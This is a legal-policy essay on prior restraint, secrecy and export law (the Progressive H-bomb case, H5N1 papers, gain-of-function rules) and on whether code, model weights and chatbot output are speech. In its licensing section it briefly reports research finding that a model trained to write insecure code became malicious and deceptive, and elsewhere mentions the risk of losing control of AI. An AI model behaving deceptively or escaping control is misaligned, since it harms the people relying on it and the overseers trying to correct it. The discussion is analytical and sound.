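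The law against disclosing Restricted Data sets a low bar for the discloser's state of mind. Someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life, but someone who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used in either way can still get up to ten years. The federal law on bomb-making instructions, by contrast, requires intent or actual knowledge. The Attorney General can also ask a judge to stop a disclosure of Restricted Data before it happens.

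### The Pentagon Papers standard

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, which Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, had copied. The Nixon administration sought injunctions to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing more of it. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to block publication, by six votes to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*.

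The Court's short joint opinion held only that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against it, and that the government had not overcome that presumption. The standard lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, in an opinion that Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". White added that the newspapers might still face criminal charges after publication. A secrecy statute can therefore support a prosecution even if it does not justify an injunction, although the accused could raise the First Amendment in the prosecution too.

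### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from published material and interviews. In February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

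Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, explaining his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had sworn that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid false leads in developing one.

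Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that citizens needed this information to judge whether official secrecy protected them. Warren saw no reason why a debate about nuclear policy required technical details of the bomb. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

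This reasoning has the same weakness as Learned Hand's formula in *Dennis*, because a terrible enough harm outweighs almost any doubt. Warren held that the government had met Stewart's test, and he formally found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by speeding up other countries' work on the weapon. But in explaining how this would happen, he found only that the article *could* let a medium-sized country move faster and *could* materially shorten the time that some countries needed. It is hard to conclude from those findings that damage would "surely" and immediately follow.

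Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers case was different: the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and, most importantly, no statute covered them. The last reason is weaker than he thought, because the First Amendment limits what Congress may put in a statute. But several justices in 1971 had objected that Congress had never authorised the injunction the President wanted, and in Warren's case the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act.

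In June the magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. The design depended on three concepts: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion* had also published articles on the subject. One *Sentinel* article suggested that soft X-rays might compress the fuel, which was correct enough to interest the judge.

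Warren refused again in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979). He held that a clerical mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles were too speculative to count. Nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read the reports while they were on the shelves. Warren took his test from *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, in which an appeals court had held that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. But that case concerned a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, and Morland had made no such promise. Applied to outsiders, the rule can bar a scientist from repeating a fact found in a public library.

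In September, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, gave his own account of the design. The government abandoned the case the next day. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the magazine ran Morland's article that November.

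No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so nobody knows whether it would have survived, and Warren's decision binds no other court. The Restricted Data provisions are still law, but it is also unclear whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret, or how much of a design must be public before anyone may publish the rest.

The case also showed a practical weakness in controlling knowledge this way. An injunction binds only the people named in it and those working with them, so anyone else can follow the same public clues to the same result. By suing, the government confirmed that Morland's article was substantially right. A secrecy law works best when few people have the information and most of them work for the state, as in the wartime bomb project.

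### The exemptions for open research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open scientific meetings. In 1982 the Defense Department pressed authors to withdraw many unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. University scientists objected that they could not do research under rules they learned about only days before a talk.

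President Ronald Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covered federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify the research. Officials could not restrict unclassified research unless a statute allowed it.

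The advantage of NSDD-189 is that it makes the government decide whether to restrict a project. Officials must do this by classifying it, ideally before it starts, and the scientist can then accept or refuse the grant on those terms. Without a classification or a statutory restriction, she is free to publish. But the directive is only a presidential policy, so a later president can change it without Congress. It also does not protect privately funded research, which includes most research on the largest AI models.

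Export-control regulations contain similar exclusions. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, require licences for some transfers of technical information as well as machines. They generally do not apply to unclassified information that is "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it. Information can qualify by appearing in journals, libraries, open conferences or public websites. An author may also send a manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence if she intends it to become public.

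A separate exclusion covers information that researchers produce in fundamental research and intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. Both companies and universities can qualify. The arms-export regulations have a narrower version, which covers research at American universities.

These exclusions are generous to open science, but in several situations they do not protect researchers. Under both sets of regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control military drones with plasma devices. The project was not open research, although his laboratory was on a campus. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see its technical data despite the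 contract's restrictions. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence.

The exclusions also protect the results of research more reliably than the information used to produce them. If a company lends a university a controlled design for an experiment, the university's plan to publish its findings does not make the design public. A cautious researcher may also be worse off than a careless one. She may need a licence to send a dangerous unclassified method only to five trusted colleagues abroad, even if she asks them to keep it secret, whereas posting it publicly on the internet makes it "published" and usually exempts it from the export rules.

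### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu tested these arrangements. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that altered viruses carrying features of H5N1 could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because flu behaves in them much as it does in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed from person to person.

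The US government had funded both projects but classified neither. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions and leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals could lawfully have ignored this advice, but they held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the full methods to health agencies and laboratories that needed them.

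The government never found a workable way to do this. It would have had to decide who should receive the details and then stop hundreds of scientists from passing them on. Restricting the details might also have brought them back under export controls, because the exclusions cover information intended for the public. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, including that the mutations could help countries monitor wild viruses. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to support publishing Fouchier's.

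Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. The Netherlands held that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of controlled technology under European Union rules. He first said he would send it without a licence, but then applied for one under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The European rules also exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", but a Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013 that neither exemption applied. The basic research exemption covered work that was not mainly directed at a practical aim, and the court thought Fouchier's work was mainly directed at one. The American definition of fundamental research expressly includes applied research, so the same paper might have been exempt if he had written it in the United States.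 A Dutch appeals court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied.

Wain-Hobson (2026) argues in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks of the experiments against their benefits before the controversy began, and that American health officials defended the work in a newspaper before other virologists could read the papers. He is a committed opponent of this research, but his point about timing is sound. By the time the advisory board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed, several laboratories knew how to make them, and the board could only advise on what to print.

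### American policy on dangerous biology

Later American policies intervened at an earlier stage, mainly through funding. In March 2012 the National Institutes of Health issued a policy on research with 15 agents and toxins. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that a review under this policy could lead to classification or loss of funding. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The order also called for a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one.

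The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. Federal agencies may not fund research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. An independent body must review research that merely has the potential to achieve one of these outcomes. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

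The policy replaces lists of particular organisms with a broader test of risk. The test covers new organisms that a list would miss, but researchers find it harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, asks how agencies will distinguish a "substantial risk" from mere potential. That distinction determines whether a project is ineligible or can still receive money after review.

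The restrictions on publication are fairly light. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and the policy suggests that editors consider reviewing risky papers more closely. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary by the health department's emergency preparedness agency, ASPR, states that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication. But a scientist may have to accept a risk plan that includes warning journals before she submits a paper or limiting how she shares information. If those terms restrict publication, her work may no longer qualify for the fundamental-research exclusion, and the policy leaves export controls in force.

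The ban does not cover most purely computational research, even if a scientist uses software to design a new organism, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. The ban applies when the scientist proposes to make the organism. The policy can leave much theory and modelling alone because it can control the later, physical step.

Private laboratories are a larger gap. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must also monitor and report dangerous research funded by others, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that no overarching federal law backs laboratory safety with legal penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls possession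 of listed agents and toxins. The new policy states that stopping all such research would require further statutory action, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still pointing this out to clients in November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system.

### Classifying AI research

Some writers on AI want controls closer to the nuclear ones. AI policy researchers Alex Mark and Aaron Scher examine the idea in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and describe a system in which AI researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. The aim is to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states, and to slow progress towards systems that nobody can control.

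The best historical example for supporters of secrecy is a voluntary one. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. A single unpublished result may therefore have delayed a German bomb considerably. But the basic physics of fission had already appeared in journals, and Szilard's group had to persuade only a few colleagues.

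Mark and Scher recognise that a compulsory scheme would face serious First Amendment problems. A court order stopping a university researcher from publishing her own work would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They concluded in September 2025 that the government would need hard evidence, and that no clear precedent allowed such a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Congress would also have to pass a new statute, because no agency had the power to classify private AI research.

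Supporters could try to avoid the objection by punishing publication afterwards. White's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case leaves some room for that, but such a law would still be content-based and face strict scrutiny. It would also work much like a licence, because a researcher who risks ten years in prison if she guesses wrong will send her draft to the government first, as *The Progressive* did. If she publishes anyway, convicting her will not make the method secret again.

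The objection is much weaker when the researcher has agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held a former CIA officer to his promise to submit his writing for review. The government could similarly run a secret AI programme, classify its results and require everyone who joined to sign an agreement, which is close to the approach in NSDD-189. This would protect methods developed inside the programme but would not restrict an outsider who discovered one independently, which is the case the Restricted Data rule was meant to cover.

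A born-secret rule for AI would also be much harder to define than one for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need a few unusual materials, and most of the technical knowledge specific to them has little civilian use. A category of "all data concerning" the design or training of superintelligence could cover a large part of machine learning. Such a rule would make papers on faster chips and better translation secret as soon as they were written, and the people sorting them would need clearance to read work that is now on public websites.

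Congress could narrow the category to specific unpublished methods that would let someone build a prohibited system much sooner. It could also require the government to go to court promptly, identify the passages it wanted removed and prove the danger. That would protect researchers more than the Atomic Energy Act does, but it would still be a prior restraint. It would also come too late whenever someone posted a method before officials knew about it. Any court would also have to decide what the paper added to what builders already knew. In Warren's case, the answer depended on sworn statements from weapons scientists in a field where the government knew more than anyone else. In AI, the people best able to answer may work for private companies that compete with the author.

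### The researcher

Suppose the researcher's method cuts the cost of training large models by 80%, which would help hospitals as well as someone building superintelligence. She works at a public university, has signed no secrecy agreement and wants to publish.

Under an AI law copied from the Restricted Data provisions, her method would be secret as soon as she wrote it down. She might not be allowed to show it to a colleague, and her honest interest in hospitals would not protect her if she had reason to believe that a foreign laboratory would benefit. A prosecutor could easily use Warren's reasoning. Like Morland's article, which was useless without a nuclear industry, the method is useless without a great many chips, but it could let someone who has the chips finish sooner.

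Current law treats her far better. Her university may publish the method as fundamental research unless the government has classified the project or she has accepted restrictions in her contract. If she moves to a company that keeps the method as a trade secret, she loses the exclusions from export controls. She may then need a licence to share it with an engineer abroad, depending on the kind of technology and the destination.

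A funding rule modelled on the 2026 biology policy would fall between these two. A federal agency could refuse to fund research that carried a substantial risk of producing a prohibited system, but the researcher could still seek private money and publish. The biology policy can exempt purely computational work because the dangerous organism has to be made in a laboratory. Her experiments consist of training models, so the same exemption would exclude nearly everything the rule was meant to cover. A drafter would have to base the limit on the size or capability of the models she trains.

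She will probably want to publish her code with the paper. A reader who cannot follow her argument may still be able to run the program.

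## Whether code and model weights are speech

A program differs legally from a paper because people can use it without reading it. American judges have argued since the 1990s about whether the First Amendment protects programs. They have barely begun to consider whether it protects model weights or the text that models produce.

### A paper, a program, a file of numbers and an answer

When the researcher finishes her project, she has a paper, the source code she used for training, the weights of the trained model, and some answers the model gave when she tested it.

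The paper only informs its readers. The source code is text in a language such as Python, so another programmer can read it to see exactly how her method works. But a computer can also carry it out once other software has translated it into object code, a version meant for machines.

Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and from which a human reader can learn almost nothing. With suitable software, a computer can use them to translate a letter or find a way into a company's network. The model's answers are mostly ordinary language that people can read, but as Mark and Scher point out, software can also convert them into actions, such as a web search. The words "delete the backups" inform a reader, but they may also cause the deletion if the model is connected to the right tools.

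Judges ask two separate questions about restrictions on code and model weights. The first, coverage, is whether the First Amendment applies at all. If it doesn't, a legislature needs little more than a rational reason for the restriction. If it does, the second question, protection, is whether the restriction fails the scrutiny that the First Amendment requires. A court can therefore find that a file is speech and still uphold the restriction.

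### The encryption and DVD cases

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but the rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

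In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit reviewed the reasoning in *Bernstein* and its successors. The *Bernstein* majority had relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state their hypotheses precisely and to let colleagues check them. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The Ninth Circuit later agreed to rehear *Bernstein* and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still quote the opinion, though no court has to follow it.

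Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to export it in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read.

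The Sixth Circuit reasoned in *Junger* that the government could rely on the code's ability to encrypt messages to justify a restriction. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which resembles the *O'Brien* test for expressive conduct and is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny. It did not decide whether the export rules met that standard.

A rule did meet it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Film studios encrypted DVDs to prevent copying, and Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked the discs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans offering the public any technology designed mainly to get around such locks. The studios won a court order barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

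The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, but accepted that source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. It upheld the Act because it applied to DeCSS for what the program did inside a computer, regardless of what Corley meant by posting it. He could still publish an essay attacking the law. But DeCSS also let people with Linux computers play discs they had bought, and the ban applied to their copies of the program too.

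### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department tried to stop publication of the files under the arms-export rules in 2013 and settled with the company in 2018. The dispute then moved to the states. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018 and that the state legislature created a new crime.

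New Jersey makes it an offence to print a gun without being a registered or licensed manufacturer. A separate offence covers giving anyone else in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a part of one. As written, the distribution offence requires no intent to help a criminal, which makes it much broader than the federal law on bomb-making instructions. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, notes that a company whose server is in Florida, or even overseas, could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloads the files.

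In February 2026 three Third Circuit judges unanimously rejected the company's challenge. They agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that anyone claiming its protection must show that the law burdens a particular use of code that communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. The judges rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can make something happen without expressing anything. They borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: robbing a bank can teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one.

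Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates, if anything. The company had listed many types of file without explaining what they contained or which of them the statute covered, and it had declined a chance to add these facts. The judges therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

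The company had also argued that nobody could tell which files "may be used" to make a gun. The judges replied that whether a particular file can program a printer to make one is a question of fact, which juries answer every day. Their answer is convincing for a file with one main function, but a law against model weights that "may be used" to design a weapon might cover every capable general-purpose model.

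In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The next month the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October, a step that requires only one justice's interest (Edwards). The Court had never ruled on whether software is speech.

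### The argument that weights are not speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable languages, discuss them with one another and study them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a large model's weights one by one, and even specialists understand little about how they produce its behaviour. People use weights to instruct a machine, not to express ideas to one another. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which may be beautiful but whose lift shafts and foundations are not speech.

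They also liken weights to object code, but they read too much into *Bernstein* when they take it to deny that object code is speech. The Ninth Circuit gave no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about whether people used it expressively, and the Second Circuit in *Corley* later accepted that it could be speech. If anything, the comparison favours people who release weights. It is imperfect, though, because a skilled programmer can work through object code and explain what each instruction does, and nobody can yet do that with the weights of a large model.

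The Third Circuit's comparison with aeronautical charts is more useful to a government defending a restriction. Other courts have treated such charts as technical products, like a compass, even though they are full of information. Pilots use a chart to fly the aircraft and don't read it as an argument. Similarly, most people who download a model want to use it and never look at its weights.

### Replies from researchers and publishers

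An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run". Some researchers inspect weights for the patterns that produce a particular behaviour, and others need them to repeat an experiment. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led a joint comment to the US government. According to Lawfare, which published an argument against any general right to distribute weights, the comment warned that export controls on publishing them might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In its own submission, CDT (2024) added that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its policy on open models.

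Something is not speech just because scientists study it. Virologists study flu samples and send them to one another, but the samples are not speech. The researchers' argument is stronger when the weights are evidence for a published claim. If a paper reports that a cheap training method makes a model deceptive, other scientists may need that model to test the claim. Releasing the weights is then part of a scientific argument, even though nobody can read them.

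Releasing a model can also be a political act, but that does not necessarily protect it from regulation. A programmer may post weights because she believes no company should control AI, and her supporters will understand her message. People also understood O'Brien's message when he burned his draft card, but he lost because the government had a reason for the law unrelated to it.

A more promising reply is that a language model exists largely to produce language. The weights then resemble a printing press, which is not speech but is hard to publish without. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A law that singled out language models because they let people publish too easily might fail for similar reasons. The comparison helps much less against a law that applied only to models able to break into computer networks, because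 people object to those models for reasons unrelated to publishing.

Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argues that computer code is speech and forms an integral part of AI models. That is true of the software that runs a model, but the weights are stored in separate files, and a legislature could restrict them without restricting the software. Open Future's point about Europe is better. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to share research results, and European judges could treat a restriction on a scientific release as an interference with that freedom without deciding whether weights are speech. The dispute would then be about whether the restriction was proportionate.

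Neither side has shown that all model weights are speech or that none are. The Third Circuit's approach suits weights reasonably well, because the same file can be evidence in a scientific dispute, a protest or just a product. But under that approach, a small laboratory may not learn whether its release counted as speech until it is in court.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined at an early stage of the case to hold that chatbots' replies were speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with chatbots on the service. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the replies. Conway let it rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she allowed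 most of the case to continue.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) opens by quoting Judge Conway's criticism that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots). TechFreedom, an American think tank that opposes much technology regulation, considers her conclusion contrary to law and logic. In *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, Weisburd traces Conway's approach to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett had suggested that a platform's choices about content might be less clearly expressive if it left them to an AI. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's order.

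Mark and Scher expect courts to protect most model-written text because people use models as tools for their own speech and readers have a right to receive it. The model itself would have no rights. Their argument is more convincing than Conway's doubt, at least when a person asks a model to draft a leaflet and then hands it out. It is weaker when a model sends commands to other software and no person reads them, because those commands closely resemble the machine instructions that *Corley* left unprotected.

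Whether a model's outputs count as speech also affects laws on its weights. If a legislature bans the release of a model because its answers would teach people to make a pathogen, a judge may treat the ban as content-based, since the danger comes from what readers learn. That reason doesn't apply to a ban on releasing a model because it can attack a power grid by itself.

### National security and the standard of review

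The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) shows how much freedom Congress has to regulate a communication technology for reasons other than the content it carries. A 2024 statute forbade companies to distribute or update the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. Congress feared that the Chinese government could collect personal data from the app's roughly 170 million American users, and that it could secretly manipulate what they saw.

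The justices unanimously upheld the statute. They assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and treated the statute as content-neutral because the concern about data collection was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and they gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the result, doubted that the statute was content-neutral but thought it would have survived even strict scrutiny.

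A government defending a law on weights would rely heavily on this decision. It could argue that it was concerned about cyberattacks, regardless of what ideas the model might express, and ask for similar deference. But the decision was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app. TikTok's owner could also have kept the service open by selling it, an alternative that a person forbidden to release her own model doesn't have.

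### A ban on release and a licence to train

If weights are not speech, Congress could ban their open release much as it bans the sale of a dangerous chemical. The ban would still have to be clear enough for people to follow, and extending it to papers about a model would raise First Amendment questions.

If a release is speech but the ban is content-neutral, courts would apply intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough interests, so preventing serious cyberattacks would certainly qualify. It would be harder to show that the ban fits the danger. A rule limited to models that had shown a specified dangerous ability in tests, with access for approved scientists, would have a good chance of being upheld. A ban on releasing any language model would probably fail because it would stop much harmless research.

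If the ban is content-based, it faces strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher compare open release with the material support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, because a released model could give terrorists abilities that they would otherwise have to pay for. In *Holder*, the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the comparison works best for help with biological weapons, and that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract.

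A licence to train that depends only on the number of chips or calculations would still look like an industrial permit, even if the finished weights counted as speech. The analysis changes if officials grant the licence only after checking the model's output, because Mark and Scher warn that tests of a model's text may count as content-based regulation. They also report research which found that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects, so a developer who retrains a model to pass a government test might also change its answers to questions outside the test.

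Mark and Scher treat such a licence as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a permit system for expression. Courts generally allow one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify a refusal. A system that neutrally regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need all of these safeguards. A careful drafter would include them anyway, since they add little burden and would matter a great deal if a court later decided that weights were speech.

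### The export rule of January 2025

The US government briefly tried to control the export of model weights, but not those already published. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly covered advanced chips but also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. There were exceptions for some companies from allied countries.

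The rule did not apply to published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because a foreign government could download a better one. As with the general exclusion for published information, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to post them publicly.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while the blueprints are posted online. The criticism is fair if the aim is to keep a given model from foreign rivals. But the rule could still work against theft and private transfers, because companies with valuable closed models have commercial reasons not to publish them. The exclusion also let the government avoid a constitutional dispute over publication.

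No court reviewed the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. A rule the department issued in January 2026 eased the licensing of some advanced chips for China but did not restore the control on model weights.

### The releaser

Suppose Congress has banned the open release of models that can break into hospital networks without human help. A developer in Pittsburgh has trained such a model and wants to post its weights, along with a paper on how it behaves and the code she used to train it.

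Pennsylvania is in the Third Circuit, so she would have to show that her release communicates ideas. She could do better than Defense Distributed by naming the claims in her paper that other scientists can check only with the weights. If she succeeded, the government would probably still win under intermediate scrutiny, as long as it could prove what the model does and she could share the weights with approved scientists. The government would have a much weaker case against her paper. Moving to Ohio would help her more with the training code than with the weights, because *Junger* dealt only with source code.

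Whether a law applies before or after release matters as much as the standard of review. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that developers who release weights cannot withdraw access to them, and that others can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Prosecuting a developer after the release might deter others, but it would not retrieve the copies. A rule requiring approval before release could prevent the harm, but if the release counts as speech, the rule is a prior restraint and needs the procedural safeguards that apply to prior restraints.

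Even if model weights are not speech, Congress would still have to decide who may have them. A hospital's security staff might want the same weights an intruder would use, because the model also finds the weaknesses that the staff have to repair.

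## Offences about tools that have lawful uses

Legislatures faced the problem of the hospital model long before anyone trained one, because bacteria, poisons and hacking programs are also useful to both attackers and defenders. Some statutes base the offence on what the holder intends to do with these things, and others on what the maker designed them to do. In 2026 the British Parliament added an offence for one kind of AI model, which offenders adapt to generate images of child sexual abuse.

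### Germs and poisons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Arms-control lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows doctors to inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, to relax muscles. An outright ban on the toxin would have prohibited that treatment, and a fixed list of banned organisms would have missed any discovered or made later.

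Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A factory may therefore hold tonnes of phosgene for making plastics, even though the gas killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

The quantity test gives investigators something to measure. A clinic can easily explain a few vials of botulinum toxin, but not a kilogram. The test only works, however, if someone inspects the stocks. The biological treaty created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, hid an enormous weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, who visit declared factories and compare their stocks with their records.

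Congress wrote the biological treaty into American criminal law as section 175 of title 18, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. Under subsection (a), a person who knowingly develops, produces, transfers or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that subsection (c) exempts "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. Subsection (b), which Congress added after the anthrax letters of 2001, sets a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify "under the circumstances".

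Because the purpose is part of the offence, the prosecution has to prove that it was not peaceful or, under subsection (b), that it did not reasonably justify what the accused had. This protects scientists better than section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act, which requires an accused reader to offer an excuse. But a scientist who planned no harm could still be convicted under subsection (b) if a jury decided that her purpose did not reasonably justify what she had.

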